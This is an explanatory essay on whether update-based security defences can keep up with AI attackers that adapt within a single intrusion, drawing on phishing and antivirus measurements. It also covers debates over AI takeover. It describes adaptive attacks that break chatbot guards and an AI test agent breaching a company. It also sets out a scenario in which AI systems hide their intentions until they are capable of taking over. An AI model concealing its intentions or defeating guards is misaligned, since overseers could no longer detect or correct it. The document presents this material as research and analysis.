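# Attackers that adapt within one intrusion and defences that adapt between releases

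## What one engagement and one release cycle are

Most defences against computer intrusion depend on someone having seen the attack before. A security company finds a malicious program on one customer's machine, works out how to detect it, and sends that detection method to all its other customers. Email providers and web browsers protect their users similarly. This works best when attackers change their methods slowly, because every reuse of an old tool gives the defender another chance to catch it. An AI system that can type a command, read the output and choose the next one may change its methods several times within one intrusion.

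A real intruder shows the slow kind of change. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, by Lockheed Martin employees Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), describes three attempts by the same intruder against the American arms manufacturer in March 2009. On 3 March, five people received an email about an aerospace conference. The attached PDF exploited a flaw in Adobe's reader software that Adobe had announced but not yet repaired, and it would have installed a backdoor, a program that gives an outsider control of the machine. The company stopped it. An email the next day had a different subject and attachment but the same exploit and backdoor, and the features it shared with the first were enough for the company to block it. Nearly three weeks later, the intruder tried again with a new sender's name, a PowerPoint file and an exploit that neither Microsoft nor the defenders had known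 about. That attempt also failed. The email came through the same internet address as the second one and carried the same backdoor.

Suppose the intruder has got in and is working remotely on one of the company's computers. The intruder tries a stolen password on a file server. The server refuses the login, with a message that this account may not log in from this computer. The intruder infers that the password is right, and a minute later uses it from a neighbouring computer. Antivirus software then deletes the intruder's copying tool, so the intruder copies the files with a program that comes with Windows. By the time an analyst opens the first alert, the intruder has abandoned both methods that set off the alarms.

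Each of the three emails was an *engagement*, one continuous attempt against one target that lasts from first contact until the attacker succeeds or gives up, or a defender ends it. Everything in the imagined version happens inside a single engagement. A *campaign* is a series of engagements against many targets using largely the same tools. STIX's *Defining Campaigns vs Threat Actors*, part of the documentation for a standard format for sharing threat data, similarly describes a campaign as activity within a limited period that uses particular techniques against a set of targets. MITRE, which keeps a widely used public catalogue of attack methods, lists a campaign in which a group compromised at least six US state government networks between May 2021 and February 2022. Usage is looser in practice, and MITRE also counts some intrusions into a single network as campaigns.

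The *release cycle* is the time from when a defender first sees a new attack to when protection against it reaches users. Lockheed Martin's analysts had nineteen days between the second email and the third, compared with about a minute in the imagined version.

Within an engagement, a *probe* is any attempt whose outcome teaches the attacker something about the defence, and *feedback* is whatever the attacker can observe afterwards. Feedback can range from a detailed score to a block with no explanation. The file server's message was informative because it distinguished a wrong password from a wrong computer. A *flagged probe* is one that the defence marks as suspicious. Enough flagged probes may lead to *lockout*, when the defender ends the engagement, for example by revoking credentials or isolating a machine. A lockout protects only the target that imposes it, and it can be disruptive.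 *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2013) advises organisations to prepare for shutting down services or disconnecting machines, and to understand beforehand what legitimate work will stop.

### How a defence recognises an attack

A *signature* is a stored pattern that identifies a known malicious file or behaviour. The strictest kind is a hash, a short code calculated from a file's exact contents. A hash almost never matches the wrong file, but an attacker can get a new one just by recompiling the program or making a trivial edit (Paine and colleagues, 2023, *Indicators of Compromise*), so a new file is not necessarily a new attack. Looser signatures look for a fragment of code or a sequence of actions that many versions share. Wordfence, which sells protection for websites built with WordPress, reports that it identified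 1,000,994 new malicious files in 2020 and issued 957 signatures to detect them, or roughly one signature per thousand files.

A *blocklist* is a list of addresses, domains or accounts already judged malicious. Software that uses one looks up each address and, on a match, refuses the connection or shows a warning. The major web browsers do this for phishing sites, the fake pages that trick people into giving away passwords. Geer and Oest (2021), in *Effectively Monitoring the Health of the Anti-phishing Ecosystem*, explain that such lists are always reactive because an address is added only after a system has discovered the page, retrieved it and confirmed what it is. The same page at a new address gets through until the system repeats those steps. Entries also go out of date, since a cloud company may reassign an attacker's old address to an innocent customer.

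A *classifier* is a model that labels an input, such as a file, an email or a request to a chatbot, as harmful or harmless. Engineers train it on many correctly labelled examples. It then scores each new input, and any score above a chosen threshold counts as harmful. Because the score depends on how closely the input resembles the training examples, a classifier can catch a file that nobody has seen before. It can also mislabel harmless files, and Microsoft acknowledges that its more aggressive classifiers sometimes do. Raising the threshold reduces those errors but lets more attacks through. Until the engineers retrain the model or move the threshold, the same input generally gets the same label, which makes it easier to find the boundary by testing inputs.

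Harmless activity that a defence wrongly flags or blocks is a *false positive*, and the risk of false positives limits how broad a rule can be. Security analysts rank clues by how hard they are for an attacker to change, in a scheme called the Pyramid of Pain. File hashes are at the bottom, followed by internet addresses, domain names, traces on machines and networks, the attacker's tools and, at the top, the attacker's way of working. Paine and colleagues observe that clues near the top last longer but are less specific, so harmless software is more likely to match them. Defenders therefore cannot base every rule on clues at the top.

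### The release cycle, step by step

The release cycle begins when somebody sees a sample. Companies collect samples from customers' machines, from each other and from systems that were successfully attacked. Wordfence went into the business of cleaning up hacked websites partly to get a steady supply, according to its *How Malware Becomes Scan Signatures*. Attackers gain by hiding samples, because this delays the start of the cycle. Geer and Oest describe phishing emails whose links lead first to a harmless-looking redirection service, and phishing pages designed to distinguish automated scanners from human visitors.

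Analysts then examine the sample and label it. At Wordfence they first run the existing signatures over it, to avoid writing a second rule for something they already detect. They also look for clues beyond the file, such as the server the program contacts. Hutchins and colleagues recommend doing the full analysis even when a defence has blocked the attack, since a blocked email may contain an exploit or backdoor that would get through by another route next time. Attackers can slow this work. Paine and colleagues mention programs that keep the server's address only in memory, or disguise it, so that the analyst has to run the program or take it apart. During the analysis, the attacker can keep using the same tool against other targets.

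Next, somebody writes a rule or retrains a model. Souppaya and Scarfone note that an organisation's own administrators can write a signature for some network attacks in minutes and have it working hours before the antivirus companies release theirs. Retraining usually takes longer, because engineers have to add the newly labelled examples to the training data, fit the model again and check that it has not become worse at detecting older attacks. Meanwhile, other customers' machines are still running the old defences, so an attacker who suspects discovery can hurry through the remaining targets or prepare a replacement.

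The fourth step is testing for false positives, which can disable the computers being protected. Wordfence's signature writers scan clean test machines, each with more than 3,000 popular WordPress add-ons, and a senior tester repeats the checks before release. AV-Comparatives' *The problem with false alarms* describes an antivirus update of April 2010 that wrongly identified a Windows system file as malicious and made computers restart endlessly. A faulty update can also do harm without a false positive. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains how a bug in the company's checking software let through a defective detection update on 19 July 2024. CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but by then it had put more than 8 million Windows systems into restart loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. An attacker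 whose new tool crashes loses only one attempt, so attackers can test far less than defenders and may already be trying the next version while the defender is still checking a rule for the last one.

The last step is distribution. Microsoft's *Use safe deployment practices to safeguard and manage your environment* describes detection updates that may go out several times a day, first to the company's own devices, then to customers who have asked for early access, and then gradually to everyone. Customers can slow this down, and may want to for business-critical servers. How soon an update arrives also depends on its type. At the time of its failure, CrowdStrike could send out new detection rules at any moment, but the machine-learning models on customers' computers changed only with a full software release, and customers could choose to stay one or two releases behind. Wordfence gives new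 signatures to paying customers immediately and to everyone else after thirty days. Attackers can keep targeting anyone who has not yet received the update.

Distributing a new defence also gives attackers a copy of it. Anyone can install an antivirus product and keep altering a malicious program until the product no longer detects it. This is *rehearsal*, testing an attack on a copy of the defence before using it on the real target, and criminals have been able to buy it as a service. The Hacker News (2025) reported that on 27 May 2025 American authorities, working with Dutch and Finnish partners, seized AVCheck, a site for checking whether antivirus programs would detect a piece of malware, along with related services for disguising malware. *AVCheck website used as an anti-malware detection tool deactivated*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), describes how criminals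 disguised a program, tested it, and used it only once it passed. The target never sees the failed versions, so a defender who relies on flagged probes to reveal an attacker gets no warning from them.

### Three things that people call adaptation

Security writers use "adaptation" to mean at least three different things, and a defence that works well against one may work poorly against another.

Polymorphic malware changes its form at random. Each copy encrypts or rearranges its code differently, so no two copies have the same hash, and this happens whether or not anybody is trying to stop it. Some malicious programs similarly use a formula to generate a long series of domain names where they might find their controller. The weakness of this blind change is that whatever produces the variety stays the same. Paine and colleagues explain that a defender who works out the formula can generate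 the list of domains too, though the list may be too long to use in full. Similarly, one good signature for the part of a program that never changes can match thousands of copies.

An attacker retools by stopping, or losing access, and returning later with a new exploit, new addresses or a new program. The intruder of 2009 did this before the third email, between engagements in what the analysts regarded as one campaign. Groups also retool on a larger scale between campaigns. Hutchins and colleagues say that persistent intruders adjust their operations according to whether each attempt succeeded or failed. But this adjustment happens between engagements, and the defender can use the same interval to analyse the last attempt and update.

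An attacker learns within an engagement only if feedback from the target on one probe affects its choice of the next while the engagement is still going on. The imagined intruder did this, because the refused password determined what the intruder tried next, and a different refusal would have led to a different move. The boundary with random change is not sharp, since an attacker who sends a hundred random variants and keeps the one that gets through has used a little feedback. Malware that calls a language model to rewrite its code may or may not be learning in this sense, depending on whether the model receives any information about what the target did.

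Researchers who test defences call an attack *static* if the attacker fixes it in advance and does not change it in response to the defence, and *adaptive* if the attacker revises it based on how the defence works or responds. Adaptive attacks include more than learning within an engagement, since the attacker may also study the defence's design beforehand or rehearse against a copy. A strong laboratory result for an adaptive attack may therefore depend on feedback that no real target would provide.

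Such tests usually measure the *attack success rate*, the share of attack attempts or test cases in which the attacker reaches the goal. The rate is easy to misread without its unit. Suppose each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success and the attacker can make twenty attempts before lockout. The success rate is then 5% per attempt but 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, per engagement. An attacker who learns from the failures would do better than 64%, and a defender who ends the engagement after the third attempt would reduce the 64% to about 14%.

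Hutchins and colleagues concluded from their experience that persistent intruders have no inherent advantage over defenders, provided that defenders put countermeasures in place faster than intruders change. Nineteen days was long enough to do that in the 2009 case, but a minute is too short for any of the release cycles above. Speed was not the only reason the third email failed in 2009, however. The intruder had replaced the exploit but kept the backdoor, and an attacker who revises every minute may also leave something important unchanged. So it is not obvious whether we can learn anything about attackers who revise their methods during an engagement from past success against attackers who retool between campaigns.

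## Three views of whether defence by updates carries over to AI attackers

Defenders have long dealt with criminals who adapt, and writers on AI disagree about how far that experience carries over to AI attackers. Some expect updates to keep up with AI attackers much as they have with human ones. Others point out that an update comes too late for victims who have already been attacked, and that some of them will not recover. A third possible view is that both sides pay too much attention to speed. Much of the debate is about AI risk in general, including AI systems that might turn against the people who built them, so parts of it need adapting before they apply to a single intrusion.

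### The precedent carries over

The hopeful case rests on these premises:

1. Spammers, fraudsters and malware authors have been adapting to defences for decades, and people still use email, bank online and run businesses on networked computers.
2. Each attack teaches every defender, because whoever deals with the first victim can pass on what they learned.
3. The most capable AI systems start out with a few developers, which gives everyone else some time to prepare before criminals have anything as good.
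4. AI speeds up the defender's release cycle as well as the attacker's revisions.
5. AI abilities grow gradually, so defenders will meet weak AI attackers before strong ones and can learn from the attacks they survive.

If all five hold, defenders who keep learning should be able to keep the damage tolerable. Different authors argue for different parts of this view. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) make the general case for adaptation, meaning reducing the harm from an AI ability without changing who has it. They doubt that governments can rely only on controlling access, because training keeps getting cheaper. They cite estimates that training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and that two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. They therefore want society to repeat a cycle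 of forecasting risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and measuring whether they worked. This resembles the release cycle, except that one round may take years and can begin before the first attack.

Their historical examples are pedestrian accidents and smoking in Britain, both of which rose and then fell. These are weak precedents for intrusion because neither involves an attacker looking for ways around the defences. Spam and malware are better precedents because the attackers do adapt. In those cases, email and networked computing survived as a whole, but many individual victims lost money or data.

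Helen Toner, who writes on AI policy, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period in which defenders can prepare. As she explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the first AI system to reach a given level of ability is very expensive, but the cost of matching it falls quickly. Something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip within a couple of years. During that time, defenders know what criminals will soon be able to do. They can warn the operators of critical infrastructure, build the best new models into widely used security software, and plan how to recover from a large attack.

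The buffer may be much shorter where the attacker is a state. According to *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, by the American think tank CSIS, most assessments suggest that China either already has models comparable to the newest ones or will have them in slightly less than a year. Still, even a few months is much longer than an intrusion. Revising its methods every minute doesn't help an attacker exploit a flaw that the defender has already fixed. The hopeful case is therefore stronger than signatures and blocklists alone would suggest, since defenders usually write those after an attack has started.

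AI could also help defenders find flaws to repair. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that the most advanced AI systems might find and fix flaws faster than widely available systems can exploit them. OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* describes a limited "defenders' window" for doing this and urges organisations to share tools and verified fixes, so that one organisation's work protects many. CSIS also expects AI to let defenders detect attacks, repair systems and recover at machine speed, but warns that this will not happen automatically.

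AI can save time on analysing a sample and writing a rule, but rushing the testing and gradual release would risk another failure like CrowdStrike's. Using AI to find a flaw also won't speed up the repair if a hospital cannot switch off the old system that contains it.

Toner's argument covers people who misuse AI. Toner is much less confident that adaptation will work against AI systems that act on their own behalf, because humanity has no experience with that problem. Even with human misuse, the buffer could be too short. Somebody might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no warning period.

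### One engagement may be one too many

The pessimistic case can accept most of the history above. It runs:

1. An update protects the people whom the attacker reaches after it arrives, and not the victim whose misfortune prompted it.
2. Nobody can undo certain kinds of harm, and after such harm there may be no later round in which to use the lesson.
3. While a defence stays fixed, the attacker learns from each probe and the defence learns nothing.
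4. A fast learner can therefore exhaust a fixed defence before any update arrives.
5. So a long record of recovering from small attacks says little about an attack from which the victim cannot recover.

The argument about irreversible harm comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would probably kill everyone. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky (2026) calls a project "oneshot" if a bad enough failure rules out another try, even if the project contains many smaller tries. For example, a shoe company can redesign its shoes many times, but its founders usually get only one chance to make the company succeed.

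One of Yudkowsky's examples is an update to NASA's Viking 1 lander, which had been working on Mars for six years. In November 1982, engineers sent it new software to protect its failing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander never received another update. The engineers had built in a way to correct mistakes from Earth, but they couldn't correct a mistake that broke the correction mechanism itself. An intruder who disables a company's security software, or takes over the server that distributes its updates, could put the company in much the same position.

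Another example, about speed, is the French defence of the Ardennes forest in 1940. France had built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along most of its borders, but left a gap at the Ardennes. French commanders calculated that a German army would need at least three days to get through, and more likely a week, which would leave time to move troops there. In May the Germans got through before the French could respond, and France fell. The plan resembled a release cycle because the defender would first notice the attack and then send the defence. It failed because the French misjudged how long each side would take.

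A comment below Yudkowsky's post contrasts war with police work. Police who fail to stop one crime can try again, but a country that loses a war may not be able to, and this matters more than whether war changes faster than crime. Defending against most computer crime is like police work in that defenders can try again after a failure. Suppose an attacker works through 1,000 companies at one an hour, and an update that stops the attack reaches all of them after 24 hours. The update saves 976 companies, which prevents nearly 98% of the damage if the losses are all about the same size. But suppose one company runs something irreplaceable. An attacker who picks targets at random has a 2.4% chance of reaching that company before the update does, while an attacker who wants that company in particular will go there first.

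Defenders have some control over how often an intrusion does irreversible harm. Nobody can take back stolen files, and a long power cut can kill people. Bernardi and colleagues concede that some AI risks could cause permanent damage if left unchecked even temporarily. They also list ways to limit the damage after a successful attack, such as backup power for hospitals, drills for restarting the electricity grid, and false documents on an arms manufacturer's servers to mislead anyone who buys stolen ones. Such measures would make some harms survivable that otherwise would not be. Yudkowsky's own concern is human extinction, which would leave nobody to repair the damage, and very few intrusions come close to that. Applied to ordinary companies, the argument is strong for a few targets and weak for the rest.

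The premises about learning come from researchers who test the defences of AI systems. In *Self-Evolving Defense*, Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026) describe a growing imbalance in attacks on chatbots and AI agents, in which the attacker tries a new framing after each failure and gradually finds the defence's boundaries, while the defence typically retains nothing. In their tests, a guard that stopped almost all fixed attacks still failed in roughly one episode in three against an attacker that adapted. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke twelve published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, though they deliberately gave the attacker plenty of computing power. Le and colleagues propose turning each successful attack into a written rule, but even this remedy adds the rule only after the episode has ended.

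These results support the claim that a fixed defence is vulnerable to an attacker that can keep trying and learn from its attempts. They are weaker evidence on whether an intruder in a company's network would have the same opportunity, because a chatbot in a test keeps answering until the attacker succeeds or runs out of queries, whereas a company can revoke the intruder's password.

### Speed is the wrong measure

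That difference is the starting point for a third position, which has the following premises:

1. Skilled human intruders already change their methods during an intrusion.
2. Some defences do not have to recognise an attack. If a stolen account has no permission to open a file, rewording the request does not help.
3. Where a defence does have to recognise the attack, an attacker can learn about it only by probing, and a probe may give the attacker away.
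4. The outcome therefore depends on what the intruder can reach and how many flagged probes it needs, and not on how many minutes it takes to think of the next one.

Support for the individual premises is easy to find. The imagined intruder who moved a stolen password to a neighbouring computer didn't need AI. When Nasr and colleagues held a contest with more than 500 human participants, people succeeded in every scenario. In July 2026, an OpenAI test agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, taking more than 17,000 actions, most of which achieved nothing. David Mytton notes in a commentary for SC Media that, according to Hugging Face, a capable human could have found the same flaws.

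Standard security advice also includes measures that work without recognising an attack. OpenAI's open letter recommends "least privilege", giving each person or program only the access it needs. Bernardi and colleagues suggest making it harder for would-be attackers to get the resources they depend on, such as the names and contact details of a company's staff. Someone can recommend such measures and still think speed matters. Mytton, who runs a security company, wants defenders to block dangerous actions whoever attempts them, and also says defence has to run as fast as the attack.

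Speed deserves serious attention. Skilled human intruders are scarce and, as Mytton observes, they have to decide how long a target is worth their time. An AI agent can follow thousands of unpromising leads. Even if a single AI intruder can do only what an expert could, many more organisations may have to face an attacker with roughly an expert's skill.

Speed also matters whenever the defender takes time to react. Suppose that an intruder needs 200 more probes to find a way in, and that an analyst locks it out 30 minutes after its first flagged probe. A person who makes one probe a minute has time for 30 more and probably fails. A program that makes ten a minute has time for 300 and gets in after 20 minutes. Speed would stop mattering only if the lockout were immediate or there were no way in.

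The third position does correct the pessimistic argument's tendency to treat the defender as the only side with something to lose. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post points out that Germany's successful attack through the Ardennes was also a oneshot plan. An intruder who depends on a secret exploit may get only one good chance to use it, because a clumsy probe can reveal the exploit to the defender and eventually to everyone else.

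### Whether weaker attackers teach defenders enough

The hopeful and pessimistic sides disagree mainly about how much defenders will have learned by the time a really dangerous attacker arrives. OpenAI has long hoped they will have learned a lot. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an early statement of its plans, the company justifies releasing less powerful systems first partly as a way to avoid "one shot to get it right" situations. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, it explains that it used to imagine artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human work, arriving suddenly. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, each with lessons for the next, though it calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive".

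In *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak defends a similar view against Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Barak argues that AI abilities have grown continuously so far and that society's defences will grow with them. In the discussion that followed, Barak gave the example of hacking, where AI would first match a top human expert of 2025, then a top hacking team, and only later the best national agencies, with noticeable gaps in between. Barak therefore expects a series of increasingly large failures before any catastrophe, which would happen only if people missed all of the many chances to prevent it.

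Yudkowsky and Soares reply that gradual progress does not remove the problem. Their online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, distinguishes the time before AI could kill everyone from the time after. Researchers can run tests only in the first period, but what they learn has to hold in the second. Suppose you are considering making your co-worker Bob dictator of your country, and you first try him out as mock dictator of your town. Bob behaves well, but the townspeople were watching and could have thrown him out, so you have learned little about what he will do with an army. Similarly, a weaker AI that behaves well may have had no realistic opportunity to behave badly.

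Barak answers that there will be many Bobs, with gradually increasing responsibilities. For the danger to stay hidden, each of them would have to conceal its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else, which Barak finds very unlikely. One commenter suggests this could happen if AI systems learn to hide their intentions reliably at one level of ability but can take over only at a much higher level. Researchers could then catch and study only systems below the first level, and a system that is bad at hiding may differ in important ways from one that is good at it. Another commenter complains that developers already respond to the failures they see with one-off patches that don't address the underlying problem.

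Both sides agree that experience with weaker systems teaches something. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher quoted in the comments on Yudkowsky's post, says that experiments and trial and error will teach us a lot, and Yudkowsky does not deny that earlier experience helps. His post describes the Mars Observer, a NASA probe that lost contact after 330 days of flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. NASA's knowledge got it almost all the way there, but fuel had probably leaked and built up during months of weightlessness, which tests on Earth could not fully reproduce. The two sides disagree about how much of the learning transfers. A commenter on Barak's review says that a machine built in America usually works in Australia too, so a change of conditions does not by itself show that the lessons will fail. *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a fictional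 dialogue, ends similarly, with one character accepting that the risk is real and asking why the other is so sure that it is high.

The hopeful side has an advantage on computer intrusion that it lacks in the debate about AI takeover, because defenders will see weak AI attacks, and probably many of them. A criminal with a mediocre AI tool can make money now and has little reason to wait for a better one.

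Defenders may not see the attacks that would teach them the most. Weak attackers tend to find the easy flaws, and repairing those leaves the harder flaws for stronger attackers. A careful attacker can rehearse in private or save its best exploit for a valuable target. Lessons from one attack may also help against only part of the next. What Lockheed Martin learned from the first two emails in 2009 helped against the reused backdoor in the third, but not against the new exploit. A lesson from a weaker attacker carries over if the stronger one still needs what the weaker one revealed, such as a flaw or a tool. Repairing a flaw helps against both, but a signature for a tool stops helping once attackers discard the tool.

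### Four questions that divide the views

Some of this disagreement is about facts that researchers can investigate. The answers would help to show how often an attacker is likely to cause irreversible harm, though they would not make that harm possible to undo.

1. How much does an attacker gain by revising its attack? If a good attack fixed in advance does almost as well, then learning within an engagement changes little and the historical precedent is more reassuring. A large gain would support the pessimists, provided that the attacker can get it with the feedback a real target gives.
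2. How many failures that the defender notices does the attacker need? An attacker who needs hundreds of flagged probes gives an alert defender many chances to end the engagement. One who needs three, or who can do most of the learning in rehearsal, gives very few.
3. Do AI intruders really learn in this way? An AI system may try thousands of things without using the result of one to choose the next, and a laboratory attack may not resemble what criminals do. If real AI intruders mostly repeat known methods quickly, existing defences have a better chance than the experiments suggest.
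4. Can defences respond in time? A new signature that arrives tomorrow is too late for today's victim, but revoking a password may take only seconds. If defenders can do that reliably without locking out too many legitimate users, a slow release cycle matters much less. If they cannot, the victim has to rely on whatever it put in place before the intruder arrived.

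## How fast updates reach users, and which attackers they stop

An update that comes too late for one victim can still protect later ones. Phishing is the best case for measuring how often this happens, because researchers can record when a fake page goes online, when people visit it and when browsers start to warn about it. In phishing, an engagement is one person's encounter with the page, and it is effectively over once the person types in a password. A campaign is the whole run of emails leading to the page.

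### How long a phishing campaign has

Sheng, Wardman and colleagues (2009), in *An Empirical Analysis of Phishing Blacklists*, tested eight anti-phishing browser toolbars on 191 phishing pages that were less than half an hour old. Most of the toolbars' blocklists caught fewer than 20% of the pages at the start. Twelve hours later, the blocklists each contained between 47% and 83% of them. Many of the attackers had finished by then, since 63% of the campaigns lasted less than two hours.

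Those figures count pages, regardless of how many people visited each one. *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) counted visits. Many fake pages load a logo or other file from the website they imitate, so the real company's servers record each visit. The researchers analysed one large financial company's records from October 2018 to September 2019, which covered 404,628 phishing addresses and about 4.8 million visits by people the company could recognise as its customers.

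The average phishing campaign lasted 21 hours from the first victim's visit to the last. Nearly nine of those hours passed before its page appeared in the industry's lists of known phishing addresses, and by then 63% of the victims had visited. Browser warnings took about seven more hours to reach their full effect. One hour after detection, attacks on people whose browsers had built-in warnings were about 72% as successful as before. The figure fell to 44% after two hours and stayed below 10% from the seventh hour.

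At least 7.4% of the recognised customers who visited a phishing page later had a fraudulent transaction on their account. The fraud came about five days after the visit on average, although the quickest thieves took less than an hour. When the blocklist failed to protect customers, the company could therefore still prevent some of the fraud by securing their accounts before anyone used the stolen passwords.

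A few campaigns were also much larger than the rest, which the 21-hour average doesn't show. The biggest tenth of the attacks accounted for 89% of the victims, and the largest ran for 259 days on a single hacked website. Browser warnings evidently did little to stop it. The study covers only one company's customers, and its method could detect about 39% of the known phishing sites that imitated the company. Pages that copy the logo instead of loading it from the company's servers leave no trace there, and they may have a different life cycle.

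Much of the delay before detection comes from having to find the phishing page, but checking a page can take an hour or more even after someone reports it. For *PhishTime*, Oest, Safaei and colleagues (2020) built 2,862 harmless imitations of PayPal phishing pages and reported them to the blocklists themselves. The simplest pages were listed after an average of 55 minutes. Common tricks, such as sending visitors through a link-shortening service, raised the average to as much as 2 hours 58 minutes. Some pages used code that revealed the phishing content only in response to a visitor's behaviour, and these escaped the blocklists entirely.

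More recent figures are no better. In *7 Days Later*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) followed 286,237 phishing addresses for five months, revisiting each live page every half hour. They measured times from when an address reached the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body that pools reports. Half of the pages were gone within 5.5 hours, and half of those imitating the US Postal Service were gone within two. Google Safe Browsing, the blocklist used by Chrome, Safari and Firefox, listed only 18.4% of the addresses. For those, the median delay was 5.8 hours, slightly longer than the median page survived.

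### From downloaded lists to live lookups

Lee and colleagues measured the version of Safe Browsing that browsers download, and Chrome no longer relies on that version alone. Its standard protection used to check each address against a list on the user's device that Chrome refreshed every 30 to 60 minutes. Google (2024) announced in March that Chrome would instead check a list on the company's servers whenever a user opened an unfamiliar page. Google said this was because most unsafe sites now existed for less than ten minutes.

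According to Google's *Real Time Mode* documentation, the browser first looks for the address in a stored collection of sites that are probably safe. If it isn't there, the browser hashes the address and sends the first four bytes of the hash to the server. The server returns every full hash on its list that begins with those bytes, and the browser shows a warning if one matches exactly. If the server doesn't answer, the browser uses the stored list. Google expected live lookups to block 25% more phishing attempts, according to 9to5Google.

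A live lookup speeds up only distribution, the last step of the release cycle. For a device that already updates on schedule, it saves at most an hour on each page. Somebody still has to find the page and confirm that it is malicious, and a page that disappears after ten minutes may be gone before then.

Google's ten minutes and the 5.5 hours that Lee and colleagues found are hard to compare. Google counts unsafe sites of every kind. Lee and colleagues could follow only phishing pages that lasted long enough for someone to report them, and they did not count the time before the report. The shortest-lived pages would rarely enter their data. Google does not explain how it calculated its number, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap this explains.

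Browser makers are also trying to assess pages that are not yet on any list. Chrome's optional Enhanced protection sends Google more information about a page and uses machine learning to assess it. Google's *Chrome Security* describes a further step, in which a small language model on the user's computer analyses a page as the user opens it and sends its findings to Safe Browsing. This helps against pages that show Google's scanners harmless content, because the model analyses the version shown to the user. It could in principle protect even the first visitor to a page.

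The first people to visit a scam site are still poorly protected. Between 1 and 28 October 2026, Kaur, Horáček and colleagues (2026), in *ReDence*, used an AI system to investigate newly registered websites and confirmed that 4,042 of the sites it flagged were scams. They then opened each one in Chrome with Enhanced protection switched on. Chrome warned about 16.3% of them immediately and 33.0% within a week. It immediately flagged 44.1% of the 934 sites designed to steal passwords, but only 7.9% of the others, which included fake shops and fake employers. Microsoft's browser protection and two popular security extensions also missed most of the sites at first, and all four tools together recognised only 27.5%.

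The figures after a week probably overstate somewhat how well Chrome blocked the sites, because the researchers reported every site as soon as they confirmed it. On the other hand, some sites may have had no visitors yet when Chrome first failed to block them.

The same study supports the hopeful view's claim that AI can speed up the defender's work. The system took a median of 44 seconds to investigate a site, and only 12 of the 4,054 sites it flagged in October turned out not to be scams. Getting the sites taken down was much slower. Of the 71 companies that hosted the sites or their domain names, 27 never replied to the researchers' reports, and almost 59% of the sites were still online after a week.

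### New malicious files

Antivirus companies have shortened the update cycle more than browser makers have, because their software can hold back a suspicious file while it checks with a server. Microsoft (2017) described such a service for Windows. Small models on the computer handle most files. When their results are uncertain, the computer sends a description of the file to Microsoft, where larger models classify it within milliseconds. Microsoft can improve the larger models without sending customers an update.

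AV-Comparatives' *Is Microsoft Defender Enough?* illustrates how much malware detection now depends on an internet connection. In a test of 10,000 malicious files in March 2026, Microsoft's antivirus was among the best products when online. Offline it detected 89.2%, missing about one file in nine, while several competitors missed about one in seventy. AV-Comparatives regards this as a design choice, since Microsoft has moved much of its detection to its servers.

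A fast answer from the server can still be wrong. If the server's model recognises a new file as malicious, even the first person targeted is safe, but if it mistakes the file for a harmless one, customers have to wait for the ordinary release cycle. Microsoft has published an example of success, in which a new campaign tried to infect more than a thousand people in half an hour and the antivirus blocked every attempt. Companies have less reason to publicise failures. AV-Comparatives' results don't establish how common failures are either, because testers can only include files that somebody already knows about.

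### Why slow updates still cost attackers money

Blocklists are worth maintaining even though many victims arrive before the warnings do, because most phishing has thin profit margins. Earlier research that Oest and Zhang's team cite found that only 5% to 8% of people click on the link in a mass phishing email. If 7.4% of those then suffer fraud, a thousand emails produce about four to six fraud victims. An attacker with returns this low needs many people to visit the same page and cannot afford to build a new one for each of them.

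Phishers therefore reuse their tools. Most start from a phishing kit, a package of ready-made pages and code that sends the stolen data to the attacker. In *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild*, Ousat, Tofighi and colleagues (2026) took apart 1,300 kits from 2020 to 2023. Of these, 276 (21%) had exactly the same underlying program structure as another kit, even where the visible pages differed. The largest family contained 17 kits that imitated American banks, all using the same code to email the stolen data. The sample contains only kits that had already been caught, and the researchers acknowledge that undetected kits may be more sophisticated.

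When attackers reuse page material or servers, a defender can learn about a whole campaign from one page. *PhishLumos* (2025) describes an AI system that starts from one phishing address and writes rules to recognise related ones. In the median campaign, its rules covered every address that investigators already knew. They also led to 77,391 new addresses, and at least one security product later flagged about four-fifths of these. Such rules would be useless against an attacker who built every page from scratch on unrelated servers.

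An example shows how timing and reuse interact. Suppose a campaign would attract 100 visitors an hour for 21 hours, or 2,100 in total. Each visitor is worth only $1 to the attacker on average, because most give nothing away. The attacker has paid $200 for the kit and $1 for the domain name. At some point the defence cuts off all the traffic at once, and the attacker has to replace whatever the defence can now recognise.

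| Cut-off | People reached | Attacker's earnings | Left after replacing the domain ($1) | Left after replacing the kit ($200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 16 | 1,600 | $1,600 | $1,599 | $1,400 |
| Minute 10 | about 17 | about $17 | about $16 | a loss of about $183 |

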